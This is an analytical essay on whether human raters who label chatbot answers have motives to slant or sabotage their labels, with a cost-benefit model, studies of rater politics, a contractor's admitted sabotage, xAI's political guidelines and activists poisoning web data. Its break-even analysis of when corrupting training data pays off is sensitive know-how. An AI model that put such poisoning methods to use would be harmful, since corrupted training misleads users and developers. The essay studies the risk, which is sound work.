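Suppose a guideline tells raters to prefer answers that make no recommendation on rent control. A campaigner votes for the answer that recommends it, hoping the chatbot will persuade users. A copywriter who has lost clients to AI picks the worse answer on every subject, hoping to spoil the product. A tenant facing eviction can't bear to reward an answer that gives landlords' arguments equal space, and would vote the same way even knowing that the developer would delete the vote.

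A large pool should discourage the campaigner and the copywriter, because both need to change the model. The tenant only wants to express a view. That isn't strategic misreporting, and the size of the pool doesn't affect the tenant's decision.

The copywriter has a harder task than the campaigner. Spoiling a single model would save few jobs, because employers who find one chatbot useless can buy a competitor's. But the campaigner gains something from every user the chatbot persuades, whatever other companies' models do. The copywriter is also much more likely to fail gold questions.

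If the developer asks raters for their personal preferences, a rater who supports rent control has no reason to lie except to gain more influence than an honest vote provides.

### Raters' politics and their labels

There is good evidence that people with different politics label the same material differently. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which a politically diverse group rated the toxicity of posts that contained anti-Black language, vulgar language, or African American English. More conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate the posts in African American English as toxic.

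Similar differences appear when people judge AI answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), people rated responses on five dimensions. Conservatives rated the responses as 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, after controlling for country, gender, age, ethnicity and the tendency of some people to give higher ratings in general.

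In this type of analysis, such percentages normally describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not points on the scale. If liberals gave a high rating half the time, a 27.9% increase in the odds would mean that conservatives gave one about 56% of the time. Some differences by race and age were larger than the political one. Black participants rated the responses as 58% more sensitive than white participants did, and people aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6% less helpful than younger people did.

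The link between politics and labels can be weak even when the material is openly political. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined about 3,000 labeling assignments on social media posts related to US elections and measured this link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The strongest link was 0.27, between political ideology and the label "speculation". The link between party affiliation and the same label was 0.17, and most others were small.

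If two political groups were equally large and a label fit half of all posts, a value of 0.27 would mean that one group applied the label about 63% of the time and the other about 37%. In the actual data, conservatives tended to use "speculation" less, yet Republicans and Independents had higher odds of using it. A rater's politics would therefore be a poor predictor of how they labeled any particular post.

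None of these studies is evidence of deceit, because a correlation between politics and labels can't show whether a label differed from what the rater sincerely thought. A conservative and a liberal can read the same post, find it offensive to different degrees, and each report exactly what they think.

Researchers could look for deliberate misreporting by telling half of a group of raters that their labels will train a chatbot with millions of users, and telling the other half that nobody will use them. If liberals' and conservatives' labels differed more in the first group, some of those raters would probably be trying to influence the chatbot. Treiman, Ho and Kool used a similar comparison to study how people respond to unfair offers of money, but nobody seems to have published a version with political labels.

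Many raters worry about what AI will do to society. In the survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 74% were concerned about AI's contribution to disinformation and 47% about its use to suppress free speech. These workers may well want different models, but someone who fears disinformation could respond by checking answers more carefully rather than misreporting their ratings.

### When lying would be worth the risk

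A rater gains from misreporting if

V × p > q × L + E + S

Here V is the dollar value the rater places on the change in the model, and p is the rater's influence, the fraction of that change they can expect to bring about. On the other side, q is the chance of being caught, L is the resulting loss, E is the cost of the extra effort, and S is scruple, the amount the rater would give up to avoid lying.

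Suppose a rater thinks a change would be worth a tenth of a cent to each of 100 million users, or $100,000 in total. The rater has a 5% chance of getting caught and losing $10,000 in earnings, an expected loss of $500.

| | Pool of 40 | Pool of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, with equal shares | 1/40 | 1/5,000 |
| Value of misreporting to a rater who cares about all users | $2,500 | $20 |
| Expected loss | $500 | $500 |
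| Net gain before effort and scruple | $2,000 | −$480 |

The break-even point is a pool of 200 raters. In a larger pool, even a rater who has no scruples about misreporting and cares about every user as much as themselves would do better to report honestly.

A rater who counts only their own benefit never gains from misreporting. Complete control over the model would be worth $0.001 to them, which they could earn in a quarter of a second at $15 an hour. Economists explain voting similarly. One ballot hardly ever decides an election, so voting makes little sense for selfish people but can make sense for those who care how the result affects millions of others.

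### The assumptions that matter most

The result for the small pool depends heavily on how much the rater cares about strangers. If the rater would give up only one cent to bring a stranger a dollar's worth of benefit, the $2,500 falls to $25. To break even in a pool of 40, the rater must value a dollar to a stranger at 20 cents or more. Few people are that generous with their own wages, though committed activists may be.

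The rater's estimate of the stakes can matter just as much. Someone who believed the change would prevent one death might value it at $5 million. One five-thousandth of that is $1,000, twice the expected loss. A large pool therefore offers less protection on subjects such as abortion or vaccines, where people on both sides think lives are at stake. If both sides lie, however, their false votes will largely cancel out.

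Influence also depends on how the other raters vote, so a rater who can't see their votes can't reliably predict it. The $2,500 figure assumes that one rater in 40 moves the chatbot 2.5% of the way from never giving the favored answer to always giving it. With beta at 0.1 and the other raters evenly split, a full switch by one rater moves the chatbot more than 24 percentage points, which is worth about $24,500. If 70% of the others favor the same answer, the switch is worth about $33.

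A rater on a narrower subject usually has more influence, but over fewer users. If one person made all the comparisons in a language with a million users, and no other data affected the model's answers in that language, the same tenth of a cent per user would come to $1,000. That is less than in the pool of 40 but still double the expected loss.

Lying is worth less to a rater who is unsure which company is the client. If the rater cares about only one company's chatbot and five companies are equally likely to be the client, the $2,500 falls to $500. That equals the expected loss, so the rater would do better to be honest if lying took even a little effort or bothered them slightly.

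The $10,000 loss is plausible for a contractor with steady work. Median earnings in the union's survey work out to $22,620 a year, so $10,000 is about five months' pay. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At that rate, a contractor earns $10,000 in 75 days. But a contractor whose project is about to end may have only $1,800 to lose, which lowers the expected loss to $90.

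The 5% chance of being caught is little more than a guess, and the result for the large pool depends on it. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $10 and a rater in a pool of 5,000 would come out $10 ahead, though almost any dislike of lying would outweigh that. Conscience can also favor misreporting, since a rater who thinks a guideline is immoral may find it more painful to follow than to break.

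Finally, the condition concerns how much influence a rater believes they have, which may be far from the truth. Someone in a pool of 5,000 who thinks they are one of 40 may take the risk and achieve almost nothing, while a specialist with real influence may never realize they have it.

### One admission of sabotage

There appears to be no public case of a rater slanting labels to make a chatbot favor a political or moral cause. No rater has publicly admitted it, no company has announced a dismissal for it, and no known court filing alleges it.

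The closest case to ideological misreporting is the anonymous contractor who told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst responses as sabotage. At other times, they paid no attention and chose at random. Only the sabotage was strategic misreporting, and it was meant to damage the models rather than promote a cause.

The contractor doubted that this made much difference, and was probably right. Suppose that 300 people share the work equally and honest raters pick the better answer 75% of the time. A single rater who always picks the worse answer would lower support for the better one from 75% to 74.75%. With beta at 0.1, the chatbot would still give the better answer more than 99.99% of the time.

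The contractor may have found the act satisfying in itself. Cox reports the contractor adding that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". If so, having little influence would not have been much of a deterrent. The account rests on one person's word, and nobody has published the labels to confirm it.

The dismissals Cox describes were for using AI, which one contractor called "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed right away. That may mean that slanted labels are rare, or that reviewers aren't looking for them. According to an internal document, some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors. In the constructed example, an equal share in a project of that size would make lying worth $10.

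People with strong professional grievances have also described their work without mentioning sabotage. According to 科技迷M, Chris, the Mercor worker who turned off his monitoring software to read instructions, used to write episodes of a television show. The production company cut his job, and he later found that it was drafting new episodes with ChatGPT. Katya had also lost work to ChatGPT and was dismayed at the thought of training a model to do her old job, but she took the work because she needed money for rent. For someone in that position, keeping the income could easily matter more than harming the product.

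### Political work at xAI

Raters are most likely to have a reason to misreport for a cause at xAI, where the guidelines are openly political and the raters know whose chatbot they are training. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. The company's raters, whom it calls tutors, had to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. In late 2024 xAI also started a "political neutrality" project, whose members wrote challenging questions about subjects such as feminism and socialism and fine-tuned Grok's responses.

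Four workers felt the training heavily favored right-wing beliefs. One described the goal as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT" and thought xAI had designed its tutor training to filter out people with left-leaning views. xAI didn't respond to Business Insider's request for comment. Another worker with experience in the industry found the job "very normal".

Some raters in these accounts disliked what they thought their employer wanted, but none described giving false labels in response. A tutor who disagreed with the guideline but followed it was reporting honestly.

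Some of the rules were so specific that tutors would have struggled to resist them quietly. In one training example, a user asks whether people can be racist against white people. Grok says yes, then adds that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalized groups differently. The training document classes this as a violation because the answer should have stayed "a hard yes", so a tutor who approved a similar answer would be breaking the rule.

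Other rules left more to tutors' judgment. Grok was supposed to avoid claiming that both sides of a question have merit "when, in fact, they do not", so tutors had to decide when one side lacked merit. A tutor with an agenda could use this rule to favor either side.

In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 of the 1,500 people on its data annotation team. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* describes the layoffs as part of a "strategic pivot" and says the company was still hiring tutors with specialist knowledge in fields such as medicine and finance. Nothing in the article suggests misconduct. If the total work stayed the same and was evenly divided, each remaining member's share rose from 0.07% to 0.1%.

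### Employees who changed a prompt or complained

The known cases of individuals interfering with a chatbot's political answers involve staff with access to its prompt. In February 2025 an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said the employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users spotted the instruction because Grok's prompt was public, and xAI removed the instruction.

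If Babuschkin's account is right, this person acted alone on a political subject but was trying to help the company. xAI also blamed an employee for the "white genocide" incident that May, according to Newsday (2025), but didn't explain the employee's motive.

Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit against xAI in which Devin Kim, a former AI engineer there, claims he complained repeatedly that the company was neglecting safety. Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation on the subject to its leaders. No reported court ruling has tested these claims, and they do not involve false labels. Still, if raters come to believe that complaining openly is as risky as lying, they have less reason to be honest.

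### Activists who target web data

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists outside the labeling industry who are openly trying to corrupt the data that models learn from and make the chatbots useless. The article warns of a large risk of collateral damage.

Their campaign shows that some people want to spoil a model, but it involves web data rather than raters' judgments. The activists don't need a vendor to hire them and have no labeling wages to lose, so their L in the cost-benefit condition is close to zero. People who would never risk a job might therefore still join. The activists also want to damage AI products in general rather than get a chatbot to recommend a policy.

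Few of these activists are likely to become raters, but one who did would already have a motive to misreport. Vendors that screen for writing ability or professional knowledge would have no particular reason to notice that motive.

### Why the lack of cases is weak evidence

The lack of reported cases is not very reassuring, because most dishonest raters probably don't get caught and most of those caught probably don't make the news. If one in a thousand of Mercor's 30,000 weekly contractors slanted labels for a cause, that would be 30 people. If the company caught 5% of them and the press reported 2% of those cases, the expected number of public cases would be 0.03. Even if one contractor in ten did it, the expected number would be only three.

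No worker in Josh Dzieza's interviews described slanting labels, but the interviews can't rule it out either. Even if 30 randomly chosen workers all truthfully said they had never done it, the true rate could be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Dzieza's sources weren't a random sample, and some may have kept quiet.

A vendor may also remove a rater for low-quality work without realizing that the rater slanted the ratings for ideological reasons, and confidentiality agreements discourage anyone involved from talking about it.

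Even if users noticed a slant, they wouldn't trace it to a rater, because it could have so many other causes. After Grok posted antisemitic comments in July 2025, Czopek (2025) pointed to Grok's training, its instructions and the material it draws on in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* xAI had recently told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The effect of a rater's few slanted comparisons would be almost impossible to distinguish from the effect of an instruction like that.

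The lack of cases is evidence against large numbers of raters crudely slanting their work, since reviewers would probably have noticed and some would have told reporters, as they did about spam and chatbot use. It is much weaker evidence against a few raters doing so carefully. Vendors could provide better evidence by publishing how many raters they remove for a consistent slant, separately from those they remove for carelessness or using AI, although these figures would miss any they failed to catch.
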